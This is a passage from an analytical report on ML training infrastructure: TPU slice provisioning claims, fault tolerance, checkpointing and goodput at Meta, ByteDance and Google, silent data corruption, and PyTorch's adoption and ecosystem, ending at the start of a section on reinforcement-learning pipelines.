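ZenML reports that the time to create a slice fell from 10–30 minutes to 20–60 seconds, roughly a thirtyfold improvement, and that recovery time after failures fell from "hours" to 2–5 minutes. Google Cloud claims much smaller gains in its documentation, with jobs starting up to five times faster and recovering up to 4.5 times faster than when the node pool has to be created again.

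The startup figures can both be right, because creating the slice is only one part of starting a job. The machines must also fetch the container, start the software and load data. In a demonstration, Google's software formed a slice of 2,048 chips in 41 seconds. If slice creation had previously taken 15 minutes and the other steps took three, the whole startup would drop from 18 minutes to about 3.7, making it about five times faster.

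The reported recovery times are harder to reconcile. Going from two hours to five minutes would be a 24-fold improvement, but the same ZenML page also describes swapping a cube as about five times faster than the old method. ZenML's *Scaling Frontier AI Models on Google Cloud TPU Infrastructure* (2026), a summary of another talk, describes a drop from "an hour" to a few minutes. Rebuilding a large pool could well have taken hours when there weren't enough healthy machines, while an hour or less may have been more typical.

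The summaries also contain minor errors. In one, the 2,048-chip slice has 512 machines in one sentence and 128 in the next; at four chips per machine, 512 is correct. Google Cloud's listings for what appear to be the original talks, *How Anthropic uses GKE and TPUs to scale resilient AI* and *Architecting for Frontier AI Labs*, contain no measurements to check the summaries against.

The choice of starting point also overstates the gain from dynamic slicing, because some of the improvement came earlier. The 10–30 minute figure describes Anthropic's practice in 2024. By the end of that year, Anthropic could already divide an existing group of 256 chips into smaller slices without rebuilding the pool, and in 2025 Google added a way to repair one machine while the rest of its pool stayed in use. Dynamic slicing also requires Ironwood, so Anthropic got it along with a new generation of chips.

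### What faster recovery saves over two months

Amazon, Google and Anthropic do not report how many days were saved on any model's schedule. The saving has to be estimated, and the estimate depends heavily on how often training runs fail, which none of them discloses either.

The table below assumes a run with 60 days of useful training and counts only the time spent getting the machines working again. For recovery that used to take an hour or two, it uses five minutes, the slower end of ZenML's range. The last column applies Google's factor of 4.5 to an hour.

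| Failures that stop the run | From one hour to 5 minutes | From two hours to 5 minutes | 4.5 times faster than one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every three days | 0.8 days saved | 1.6 days saved | 0.6 days saved |
| One a day | 2.3 days saved | 4.8 days saved | 1.9 days saved |
| Four a day | 9.2 days saved | 19.2 days saved | 7.8 days saved |

With one failure a day, the first column comes to 60 failures × 55 minutes, or 55 hours. That is a little over 1% of the invented 200-day cycle used earlier, but it is still a lot of machine time, about 458,000 chip-hours on 8,320 chips (the size of a 130-cube slice).

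The bottom row probably describes a cluster in serious trouble. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* gives a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres. At that rate, 60 days of useful training takes about 64.5 days, so perfect reliability would save about 4.5 days. Anthropic's runs may lose more or less time than Google's. ZenML's second summary gives 97% goodput for Anthropic, but the same page earlier gives 97% as a general figure for TPUs, so it may not be a measurement of Claude's training. Raising goodput from 93% to 97% would save about 2.7 days on the same 60 days of useful training.

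None of these figures includes the work lost since the last checkpoint, which faster recovery doesn't bring back.

### Waiting for machines

Small experiments may gain more from dynamic slicing than long runs do. If a one-hour experiment needs a new slice, cutting the time to create it from 20 minutes to one would give the result after 61 minutes instead of 80. Saving 19 minutes on a two-month run would make almost no difference. Experiments benefit only when they need a new arrangement of chips and chips are available.

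Often they aren't free, and then a researcher may wait much longer for a turn than for a slice. Barrett and Bartoletti (2026), in *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October*, describe how AI21, an AI developer and Google customer, moved training of its Jamba models to Google's Kubernetes service on Nvidia GPUs. AI21 says waiting times for high-priority jobs fell from 72 hours to 12, and manual schedule adjustments by its staff fell from 20 a week to none.

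That saves 60 hours on a single job, more than the 55 hours that faster recovery saved over the two-month run with one failure a day. If a project needed five high-priority jobs that each depended on the previous one's result, it could finish 12.5 days earlier. It would save much less time if the jobs waited in the queue at the same time.

The figure comes from AI21 through Google, its supplier, and Google doesn't say how many GPUs AI21 had before and after the move. Queues can get shorter because better scheduling puts idle machines to use or because there are more machines.

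## Surviving hardware failures in month-long runs: Meta, ByteDance and Google

A two-month training run on ten thousand chips will have dozens or hundreds of failures. Anthropic doesn't say how often its runs fail, but Meta, Google and ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok) have published details of failures in their runs and the share of time their chips did useful work. This is better evidence than a customer story, although the companies still choose what to publish.

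### Why one fault stops the whole run

In each training step, every GPU uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change. The GPUs then add up these results, known as gradients, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. The addition finishes only when every GPU in the group has contributed, so if one fails, the rest wait for it. With NCCL, Nvidia's standard library for communication between GPUs, the wait lasts ten minutes by default (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *FFTrainer*).

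When a GPU fails, the whole job stops because the other GPUs can't continue without it. NCCL requires all the members of a group to be specified when the job starts, and the failed GPU usually held a slice of the model, because large models don't fit on one GPU. The software then finds a replacement machine, starts a container on it, reconnects all the GPUs, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the training steps done since it was saved.

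Zhao and colleagues put the average time before a GPU fails at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or at least nine years. But if failures are independent, 16,384 GPUs that average 80,000 hours each will together have a failure about every five hours.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists what interrupted 54 days of pretraining for a 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 GPUs. GPU faults caused 268 interruptions, one every 4.8 hours. (The paper puts the GPU share of unexpected interruptions at 58.7%, but its own counts make it 64%, because the percentage printed for the largest category is wrong.) Networks, other hardware, software bugs and planned maintenance brought the total to 466, one every 2.8 hours.

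Doubling the number of GPUs would halve the time between failures if each machine stayed equally reliable, but in practice reliability changes too. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, which used sixteen times as many GPUs but failed only about three times as often. Newer chips can also be less reliable. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which Nvidia's H100 GPUs had serious memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory.

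### The arithmetic of lost time

Pausing to save a checkpoint costs time, and so does repeating the work done since the last one. Supercomputing engineers faced this trade-off long before AI developers did, and a simple formula describes it. Let C be the time for which training pauses to save, τ the interval between saves, M the mean time between failures, and R the time from a failure until training resumes. To a first approximation,

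share of time lost = C/τ + τ/(2M) + R/M

C/τ is the share of time spent saving. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and destroys τ/2 of work, so the share of time lost this way is τ/(2M). Restarting the machines takes a further R/M. Saving more often raises C/τ and lowers τ/(2M). Their sum is smallest where its rate of change, −C/τ² + 1/(2M), equals zero, so the best interval is √(2CM).

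Suppose M is 180 minutes, close to Llama 3's figure. If a save pauses training for 2 minutes and recovery takes 10, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 180), or about 27 minutes. The loss is then 7.5% + 7.5% + 5.6%, or about 20%. If a save takes 0.1 minutes (six seconds) and recovery takes 2 minutes, the best interval drops to 6 minutes and the loss to about 4%. A run with 60 days of useful work would take about 75 calendar days with the slower saves and recovery, and 63 with the faster ones.

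| Pause per save | Recovery time | Best interval | Time lost | Days for 60 days of useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 27 minutes | 20.5% | 75.4 |
| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 27 minutes | 16.0% | 71.4 |
| 0.1 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 8.9% | 65.9 |
| 0.1 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 4.4% | 62.8 |

Faster saving alone cuts nearly ten days from the hypothetical 200-day cycle, and faster recovery alone cuts four. Together they cut about 12.6 days, or roughly 6%.

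The slow settings are plausible. Zhao and colleagues, who use nearly the same formula, calculate a 19% loss for a failure every three hours and a save every 30 minutes, even if saving takes no time. That result implies a recovery time of more than 20 minutes. The formula becomes unreliable when failures come almost as often as saves, because it ignores failures during recovery.

### From a person at the queue to automatic replacement

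Checkpoint and restart comes from supercomputing, where users submit a job to a queue and resubmit it if it fails. Some AI developers still work this way. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, describes how staff had to submit a new Slurm job by hand after each error, though Slurm also lets users queue follow-on jobs in advance. The 65-billion-parameter model in *LLM360 K2* (2025) trained on 480 GPUs in 60 nodes, with four spare nodes. When a node failed, the team swapped in a spare and relaunched from the latest checkpoint.

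That is manageable when hardware problems occur about once a week, as they did for K2. Llama 3's training run stopped eight or nine times a day, including at night. If staff had taken an hour to notice each stop and restart the job, R/M alone would have exceeded a third.

In cloud engineering, software handles health checks, spare machines and replacements. In the version that *MoFa* (2025) describes, the training framework restarts a process that crashes because of a software error. After a hardware fault, Kubernetes moves only the affected pods to other machines. If the cause is unknown, Kubernetes reschedules the whole job.

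Checkpoints limit how much work a failure destroys, while health checks and spare machines limit how long the cluster stands idle. Large AI developers use both. Meta reported that over 54 days of training Llama 3, only three of 466 interruptions needed significant manual work, and more than 90% of the time went to useful training. The remaining time was less than 130 hours, so each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average, including repeated work. Meta has no comparable run without automation, but people restarting jobs by hand probably could not have matched that.

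ByteDance had similar results slightly earlier. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that one run on more than 10,000 GPUs restarted over 100 times in several weeks. Software found and fixed more than 90% of the faults automatically. Detecting and diagnosing a failure took under ten minutes on average, and the run regained its earlier progress within 15 minutes of reloading a checkpoint. Useful time was again above 90%. If the run lasted three weeks, it failed about every five hours and lost up to 25 minutes each time, or about 8% of its total time, which is consistent with the reported useful time.

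### Faster detection and repair at ByteDance

ByteDance's later system, ByteRobust, shortens both the wait for a timeout and the search for the faulty machine. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. Most produced an error message, but in about 11% the job hung, slowed down or produced invalid numbers without one. Another 17% were deliberate restarts to change the code or the data.

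ByteRobust extends Kubernetes with its own type of job, although ByteDance replaced etcd and the standard scheduler with internal systems. It handles a failure roughly as follows:

1. A program in each pod checks the network, GPUs and operating system every 2 to 30 seconds. If a check clearly identifies a bad machine, the software stops the job and removes that machine.
2. If the cause is unclear, the software tests the hardware while the job is stopped.
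3. If the tests find nothing, it restarts the job on the same machines, in case the fault was temporary.
4. If the job fails again, it undoes the latest change to the code.
5. If that doesn't help either, it reruns parts of the job on small groups of machines to find one that miscalculates.

Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, removing a machine after a health check solved 32.5% of failures and retrying solved 22.7%. Undoing code changes fixed 9.2%, and the group reruns were necessary for only 1.2%. *Leto* cites another study, on 256 GPUs, in which restarting the training processes resolved 73% of failures. The *Leto* system therefore restarts on the surviving hardware wherever it can, so no new machine has to join the job.

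Hangs are harder to diagnose, because every GPU appears to be waiting. ByteRobust compares which line of code each process has reached. Most healthy processes are at the same point, so it looks for the outliers and removes their whole group of machines, often eight at a time. Usually only one or two of the eight are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the waste, since thousands of GPUs would sit idle during a search for the exact machine.

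ByteDance replaces failed machines from a pool of spares that already have the container installed and have passed their checks. It sizes the pool from past failure rates to cover 99% of cases. A job on 1,024 machines needs four spares. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, restarting this way was about 11 times faster than sending the whole job back to the queue.

ByteDance's three-month production run on 9,600 GPUs reached up to 97% useful time, higher than Llama 3's figure. The advantage seems to come mainly from stopping less often rather than from faster repair. Wan and colleagues list 175 resolved incidents for the run, about one every 12 hours. At 97% useful time, the run lost about 65 hours, or 22 minutes per incident, while Meta lost less than 17 minutes per interruption. The companies may count incidents differently, though.

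### Keeping copies in memory

For Gemini Ultra, the largest model of the first Gemini generation, Google kept redundant copies of the model's state in the machines' memory and, after a hardware failure, recovered directly from an intact copy. *Gemini* reports that the usual method of saving checkpoints to storage at intervals could not have kept goodput high for this model. Keeping copies in memory nearly eliminates the time spent saving and repeating work, and it also shortens recovery.

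Google credits this change for the rise in goodput from 85% to 97%. The 85% comes from its earlier models PaLM and PaLM-2, which were trained on different hardware and software and at a smaller scale. Gemini's larger job should have failed more often, which makes the improvement more impressive. Google also kept a few spare cubes of chips in each supercomputer, which its optical switches could connect in about ten seconds. Dynamic slicing later gave Anthropic's jobs the same flexibility. Google's report doesn't separate the effect of the spares from that of the copies.

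ByteRobust does something similar at every training step. Each GPU uses gaps in the normal communication to send its part of the training state to a machine outside its group, so a backup survives even when the software removes a whole group. For a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs, a standard save paused training for 13 seconds, while ByteRobust's paused it for 0.02 seconds. Saving at every step slowed training by less than 1%.

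The worked example assumed that a slow save took two minutes. With the 13-second save instead and ten minutes of recovery, the loss would be about 10.5% and the run would take 67 days. Recovery would account for more than half of that loss, so a team gains less from keeping copies in memory if its storage was already fast.

Zhao and colleagues combine frequent saves with faster restarts. Many GPUs hold identical parts of the model's state, so the system saves only the parts that no other GPU has and sends them when the network is idle. On 128 GPUs in 16 servers, recovery time fell from about 1,000 seconds to 29. The old figure may include a ten-minute default timeout, though, which a team could shorten without a new system. The cluster is also too small to show much about reconnecting the GPUs, the step that slows down most as clusters grow.

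### Training through a failure

In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that reconnecting took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Finding a replacement machine could take up to five minutes if no spare was waiting, and the first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. The whole recovery took about ten minutes, even after a lot of work to shorten it. They expected a failure every 18 minutes at this scale, so recovery would take up 56% of the time, leaving 44% for training before counting any repeated work.

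They keep the healthy machines running by dividing the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each holding a complete copy of the model and training on different data. If a GPU fails, its group stops. The other eleven wait for a 60-second timeout, drop the failed group and continue with slightly less data per step.

The failed group restarts in the background and rejoins without making the others wait. It copies the current weights from a healthy group while that group works on the next step, and contributes zeros to the sum of gradients at the end of that step. Every group then applies the same change to the same weights, so all twelve are identical again.

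Salpekar and colleagues tested this once at full size by deliberately stopping one group in a run on 98,000 GPUs. They put the total interruption at three minutes, down from ten, and calculate that useful time would rise from 44% to 80%. (Their printed formula has 11/18 where it should have 11/12, but 80% is correct.) They appear to get three minutes by assuming that two fixes made after the test will work. In the test, handling the failure took three minutes and rejoining took about 100 seconds more, which would make useful time about 72%.

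The estimate of one failure every 18 minutes matters even more. The same engineers report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a job on 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, a 98,000-GPU cluster with eight GPUs per server would have a failure about every 50 minutes. With ordinary restarts, 80% of the time would then be useful, and training through failures would raise this to about 93%. A new cluster may well be less reliable than an established one, so 18 minutes could be right at first, but the benefit of training through failures would shrink as the hardware became more reliable.

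Dropping groups also changes how much data the model learns from in each step. In tests with small models on 256 GPUs, this caused temporary fluctuations but no clear difference in final quality. The comparison is too expensive to repeat at full size.

Google has used a similar method in production. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. When part of the system failed, the rest continued at about 97% of normal speed while the failed part recovered. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more if the whole job had waited for healthy machines. At three failures an hour, ten-minute waits would have taken up half of the run.

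Another approach gives the failed node's work to a neighbour. In *MeCeFO* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025), the neighbour skips or approximates parts of the calculation so that it doesn't have to do twice as much. Frequent failures reduced the training speed of a 7-billion-parameter model by 4.18%, and the model performed about as well. Developers of much larger models may want tests at their own scale before accepting approximate gradients.

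### Errors that nobody notices

Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong results. Engineers call this silent data corruption because no error message appears. When the GPUs add up their gradients, one wrong number can affect the weights on every machine. Checkpoints may then contain the damage, so the team has to find out when the problem started and restart from a checkpoint saved before then.

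At Gemini Ultra's scale, Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions to it. Salpekar and colleagues report 37 interruptions from invalid numbers or silent corruption in the 32,000-GPU job, and traced them all to seven machines. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring values out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous.

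ByteDance found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of faulty GPUs, and identifying one of them took more than eight hours of testing. Its ByteRobust software finds machines with faulty GPUs more quickly by rerunning a small version of the job on different groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is bad. ByteRobust first tests six groups of four neighbouring machines, and the group containing machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups the machines by taking every sixth one, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failed groups. Even so, ByteRobust took an average of 71 minutes to resolve incidents with invalid numbers, compared with 93 seconds for common GPU software errors.

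Google made its training repeatable, so the same step on the same data gives exactly the same result. During Gemini 2.5's training, the system immediately reran any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results from each chip. It reran about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those reruns revealed real corruption. Finding a bad chip took a few minutes, while in earlier large runs it could take many hours.

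To test how much harm undetected faults do, *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults in Nvidia's H100 chip and copied the resulting errors into 7,664 training runs of two small language models. Between 57% and 76% of the runs finished with normal quality on the main measure. The rest crashed or produced worse models, sometimes with no invalid number to trigger an alarm. Faults that affected 1% of steps or fewer made no measurable difference to the main measure, but some models that scored normally on it did worse on language tests.

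These models had at most 355 million parameters and trained on 16 GPUs, so one bad GPU had far more influence than it would among 16,000. But a large run lasts longer and has many more chips that could go wrong. Tyagi and colleagues' results make it plausible that most silent faults do little harm, though a team can't tell in advance which ones will be harmful.

### Goodput since 2023

Goodput has not risen steadily as tools have improved. Two years after Google reported 97%, the Gemini 2.5 run spent 93.4% of its time computing. About 4.5% of the steps it computed were repeats for debugging the model, so its goodput would be about 89% under Google's 2023 definition, which counts only new steps. The later run had much better recovery software, but it also used more hardware, which failed several times an hour.

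Some of the improvement elsewhere came from machines failing less often. Meta's older OPT model, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), suffered more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on only 992 GPUs. Dividing the GPU-hours by the number of interruptions allows a rough comparison between runs of different sizes:

| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Useful time |
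|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT | 992 | about 8 hours | about 8,000 | not given |
| Meta, Llama 3 | about 16,000 | 2.8 hours | about 46,000 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | about 12 hours | about 120,000 | up to 97% |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | about 83,000 | 95–97% |

The Meta job on 32,000 GPUs ran about as long between interruptions as Llama 3's training had on half as many. Salpekar and colleagues attribute part of this to fixing particular kinds of GPU failure and quickly removing malfunctioning GPUs. This follows the cloud-computing practice of checking machines continuously, which prevents interruptions as well as shortening them.

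Not every team reaches these levels. During part of the training of *Apertus 1.5*, progress over elapsed time was about 30% slower than the running job's speed suggested. Teams need the right software and experience to use a published method.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because one job contains several kinds of program, some generating attempts and others training the model. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that restarts only the kind of program that failed. It reached 80% useful time in a deliberately harsh test on an 8-billion-parameter model, which its developers report as 20% higher than ByteRobust's.

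Such comparisons usually come from the developers of the new method. *FailBench*, published in October 2026, provides a way to test eight recovery methods on the same cluster with the same faults, across seven ways of dividing up the training work. Its developers say no earlier study had done this.

Goodput also doesn't measure how fast the chips work while they are running. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how the developers of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, made training 13.7% faster by fixing a mismatch between number formats. In tests reported in *MegaScale*, ByteDance's training software was up to 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM, a standard open framework, partly because of changes to the model and the training algorithm. During the two production runs that Wan and colleagues describe, engineers kept improving the code and raised the computing speed by factors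 of 1.25 and 1.58. Quick restarts let them install those updates with less delay, but the runs had only 20 and 31 manual restarts, so even ten extra minutes for each would have added only about three to five hours to a run.

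## PyTorch as a shared framework, and OpenAI's switch to it in 2020

How fast researchers can try out ideas before a long run depends partly on their framework, the library in which they write and train neural networks. OpenAI published a figure for this too. In January 2020 it announced that it would make PyTorch its main framework. PyTorch is open-source software that Facebook, now Meta, had released about three years earlier. According to OpenAI (2020), switching had cut its iteration time on ideas in generative modelling "from weeks to days". (Generative models produce text, images or other content.)

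### What a framework does for a researcher

To adjust a network's weights, training software needs each weight's gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes.

A tiny model might have two weights, w and b, and predict w × x + b. With w = 2, b = 1 and x = 3, it predicts 7. If the correct answer is 10, the prediction is off by −3, and the error, which is the square of that, is 9. The framework records each operation as the model calculates and then works backwards through the record:

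1. The error changes by 2 × (−3) = −6 for each unit of change in the prediction.
2. The prediction rises by 1 for each unit of b, so the gradient of b is −6.
3. The prediction rises by 3 for each unit of w, because x is 3, so the gradient of w is −6 × 3 = −18.

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. If training moves each weight by a hundredth of its gradient, w becomes 2.18 and b becomes 1.06. The model then predicts 7.6, and the error falls to 5.76.

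Deriving the gradients of a real network by hand would take a long time, and the researcher would have to do it again after every change to the design. With a framework, the researcher writes only the code for the prediction and the error, and the software computes the gradients.

Frameworks also come with fast GPU code. Multiplying large matrices quickly takes routines, called kernels, that specialists tune for each kind of chip. The researcher writes one line of code, and the framework picks the right kernel. In *Igniting Innovation*, a study of who contributes to PyTorch, Yue and Nagle (2025) say that automatic gradients and fast training on different chips and clusters set it apart from ordinary numerical software. They report that almost 70% of machine-learning papers with published code use PyTorch.

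### Building first or running at once

TensorFlow, the framework that Google made open source in November 2015, already offered automatic gradients and fast GPU code. In early TensorFlow, though, Python code built a graph, a complete description of the calculation, which ran only when a separate command sent data through it. PyTorch runs each line immediately, as ordinary Python does.

Suppose a program calculates p = 1 − q and then an error of −log(p). If q is exactly 1 for one piece of data, p is 0 and the error is infinite, which ruins the training run. In PyTorch the researcher can print p straight after the line that calculates it and see the zero. In early TensorFlow the same print command showed only a description of p, with its name and type, because p had not been calculated yet. Running the graph returned an infinite error without showing which step had caused it. The researcher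 had to request p as an extra output, or add a special printing step to the graph, and run everything again. This was much more of a problem in a network with hundreds of steps.

For *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, Langenkamp and Yue (2022) interviewed 23 people about the open-source tools they use to build models. According to a summary by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, several said that TensorFlow's graphs were counter-intuitive and that this had led them to PyTorch. PyTorch runs code immediately, which also made some designs easier to think of. The summary gives the example of the Tree-LSTM, a network whose structure changes with the grammar of each sentence.

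Graphs had an advantage because software that has the whole calculation in advance can rearrange it to run faster. Researchers still preferred PyTorch, and Google adopted its style in TensorFlow 2, released in 2019. By June 2022 PyTorch accounted for 62% of the published code for research papers and TensorFlow for 7%.

### "From weeks to days"

OpenAI gave its figure in half a sentence of a short announcement, and didn't say how many projects it had timed, what counted as an iteration or which framework the researchers had used before. A drop from weeks to days could mean the work became 2.3 times faster (from two weeks to six days) or 14 times faster (from four weeks to two days).

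How much a better framework helps also depends on what researchers are doing, because it speeds up only some of the work. Suppose that testing an idea takes eight days of writing and debugging code and two days of training. If a better framework cuts the coding to two days, the total drops from ten days to four. If training takes ten days instead, the same change cuts the total from 18 days to 12. Researchers working with larger models therefore gain proportionally less, unless the framework also speeds up training.

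OpenAI had no comparison either, such as the same idea implemented in both frameworks. Its clusters were growing in those years, so researchers may also have spent less time waiting for machines. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it had been using many frameworks, choosing each for its strengths, and wanted one so that its teams could more easily share fast versions of their models. Part of the time saved may have come from agreeing on any single framework, and by then TensorFlow also ran code immediately.

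Switching to PyTorch took work that OpenAI didn't count. OpenAI still had to connect PyTorch to its own kernels for block-sparse networks, in which whole blocks of weights are zero and the chip can skip them.

Still, this statement is more credible than the Kubernetes figure in one respect, since it didn't come from an organisation that promotes the software. PyTorch belonged to Facebook, and OpenAI had little to gain by praising it. Saving weeks is also plausible if most of the time had been spent finding bugs.

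On the most generous reading of the figure, every experiment in the invented 200-day cycle would become five times faster, which would cut the 70 days of experiments to 14 and the whole cycle to 144 days. But a team gets this speedup only once, when it replaces a worse tool. A lab that switched in 2020 has since gained only from improvements to PyTorch itself, so the switch can't explain any further drop in its development time.

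### Testing what the tools are worth

Langenkamp and Yue's interviewees gave other examples of how shared tools help. PyTorch Lightning, an add-on, summarises a network's weights and saves hours of debugging. Someone stuck on a PyTorch problem can usually solve it with one web search, because tens of thousands of other users have posted questions and answers. These are opinions and examples without timings, and because every interviewee relied on such tools, none could compare working with and without them.

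*Nailing Prediction*, by Bojinov, Yue and Hamilton, made that comparison, though not with PyTorch. The researchers gave teams from US universities 48 hours to predict which water pumps in Tanzania would fail. They randomly barred half of the 122 teams that started from using software libraries for advanced machine-learning models. The barred teams could write their own versions or use simpler standard methods. These teams scored about 30% worse, on a scale from a basic prediction to the best score in the contest. Retraining the winning models on only 10–15% of the data caused a similar loss.

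Random assignment makes this better evidence than any before-and-after account. However, only 68 teams submitted a score, and the contest measured how good a model they could build in a fixed time, not how quickly they could build it. The problem was also tiny compared with building a language model. The barred teams lost every library for advanced models, whereas OpenAI was only switching frameworks, which would probably make less difference.

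### More people who can do the work

A free framework might also speed up a field by making the necessary skills easier to learn. Rock (2022) studied this in *Engineering value* using the release of TensorFlow, because few outsiders had expected Google to give away such important software.

In Rock's model, people learn a skill when the extra pay exceeds the cost of learning it, which is lower for abler people. If learning costs $20,000 divided by a person's ability score, and the skill adds $10,000 in pay, only people with a score above 2 will learn it. If that cost is halved, everybody with a score above 1 will. Employers that have already invested in AI can then hire the people they need more cheaply.

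Rock combined listed companies' accounts and market values with the skills their workers reported on LinkedIn, for every quarter from 2014 to 2017. Reported AI skills rose rapidly after the release. Companies that already had these skills gained more value than the others, by about $11 million for each extra 1% of AI skills in Rock's main summary. The figure was nearly $3.3 million for companies in the third and fourth of five groups ranked by AI skills. Rock found no such jump in similar tests on several related skills, so a general boom in technology shares is a less likely explanation.

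Market value reflects what investors expect, and Rock found no matching rise in productivity during those years. The study is decent evidence that investors expected AI staff to become easier to find, but it doesn't show that any company built a model sooner.

### Who writes the shared code

If rival companies share the work of maintaining a framework, each can spend more time on other things. In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) examined how much companies share this work on PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face for downloading and adapting trained models. They analysed every code change up to September 2022, mapped which companies had worked on the same files, and interviewed ten developers.

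Most of the work on each open-source project came from the company in charge of it. Meta made 84% of the changes to PyTorch, Google 85% of those to TensorFlow and Hugging Face 91% of those to Transformers. Meta also paid for some of PyTorch's outside contributions, through the consultancy Quansight. Chip makers contributed to PyTorch because customers would buy from a rival if it ran poorly on their chips, and they met Meta's engineers privately to coordinate releases.

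In September 2022, Meta handed control of PyTorch to a foundation in which several companies vote, run by the non-profit Linux Foundation. Yue and Nagle studied how contributions changed, using records of 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. The share of contributors from outside companies who were active in an average month rose from 11.2% before the handover to 15.0% after it. Yue and Nagle call this a rise of about 25%, but they divide by the later figure, and measured from the starting level it is about 35%. Compared with contributors with no known company, the increase was not statistically significant.

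Chip makers account for the rise. Their monthly activity roughly doubled, from 9.9% to 20.2% of contributors. (Yue and Nagle report the increase as 47%, mainly because they again divide by the later figure.) Other outside companies contributed slightly less than before. Chip makers did not become similarly more active on TensorFlow, so the rush into AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably wasn't the cause. Meta's activity peaked during the transition and then fell back to about its earlier level. Yue and Nagle conclude that the project's overall gain was small.

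Neither study measures development speed, but they help explain why a small lab wouldn't want to write its own framework. More than 1,400 people at Meta contributed to PyTorch in the three and a half years that Yue and Nagle cover, many only occasionally, and few other organisations could have paid for that. Each chip maker's work also saves effort for everyone who uses its chips.

### When an idea doesn't fit the framework

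The same concentration of effort can slow down researchers whose ideas need different tools. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, the most popular open-source tool for automated planning. Planning is an older branch of AI in which software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Fast Downward was hard to install, and web searches for its error messages usually found no answer. They argue that these difficulties push researchers towards deep learning (the use of large neural networks) for reasons unrelated to its scientific merit. They can't say how large the effect is, because nobody knows how planning would have progressed with the same support.

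Moving to a different chip causes a similar problem that is easier to measure. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested whether functions of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX worked on both GPUs and TPUs. Google designed JAX with its TPU chips in mind. For each framework, they took the 20 most used functions and a random sample of the others, about 65 in all, and ran the framework's own tests on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU. The table gives the share of functions that failed at least some of their tests.

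| Framework | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 1.12 | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow 2.11 | 22% | 29% |
| JAX 0.4.8 | 2% | 3% |

PyTorch's 20 most used functions did no better, with 46% failing on the TPU. Some functions had no TPU version, and others didn't accept a particular number format.

Functions that did work were often much slower. On the TPU, 81% of the PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time took more than ten times as long. A sorting function slowed from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds, a factor of about 6,000. But convolution, the main operation in many image networks, took only about 1.5 times as long. This suggests that much of the slowdown is a fixed delay in preparing each function, which matters far less in a training run that repeats the same steps for weeks. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that their short tests differ from real training.

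Their figures are also old, since they are for PyTorch 1.12, which came out in 2022 and has since been replaced by version 2. Google was one of the chip makers whose contributions to PyTorch rose most clearly around the time of the handover, and Yue and Nagle found that almost all of its work went into the package that lets PyTorch run on TPUs, so today's failure rate is probably lower than 44%. New chips alone hadn't lowered failure rates, which were almost the same on Nvidia's newer A100 as on the T4.

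This kind of lock-in affects developers of large language models least. Their networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which framework developers and chip makers have strong reasons to optimise. A lab as large as Anthropic can also make its software run on three families of chips. Lock-in mainly hurts small teams with unusual ideas, who may have to write their own kernels before they can test them.

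## Reinforcement learning built on open inference engines: vLLM and verl

A framework such as PyTorch provides most of what pretraining needs, but reinforcement learning also requires an inference engine to run throughout. Free engines, and free libraries that connect them to the training software, can therefore shorten post-training.

### One step of reinforcement learning

A single step works like this:

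1. The inference engine loads the current weights and writes several answers to each question in a batch. As an example of a typical size, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, give 128 questions with 16 answers each.
2. A checker scores every answer, for instance by running the model's code against tests.
3. The training software recalculates how likely the model was to write each token, then adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely.
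4. The new weights go to the inference engine, and the next step begins.

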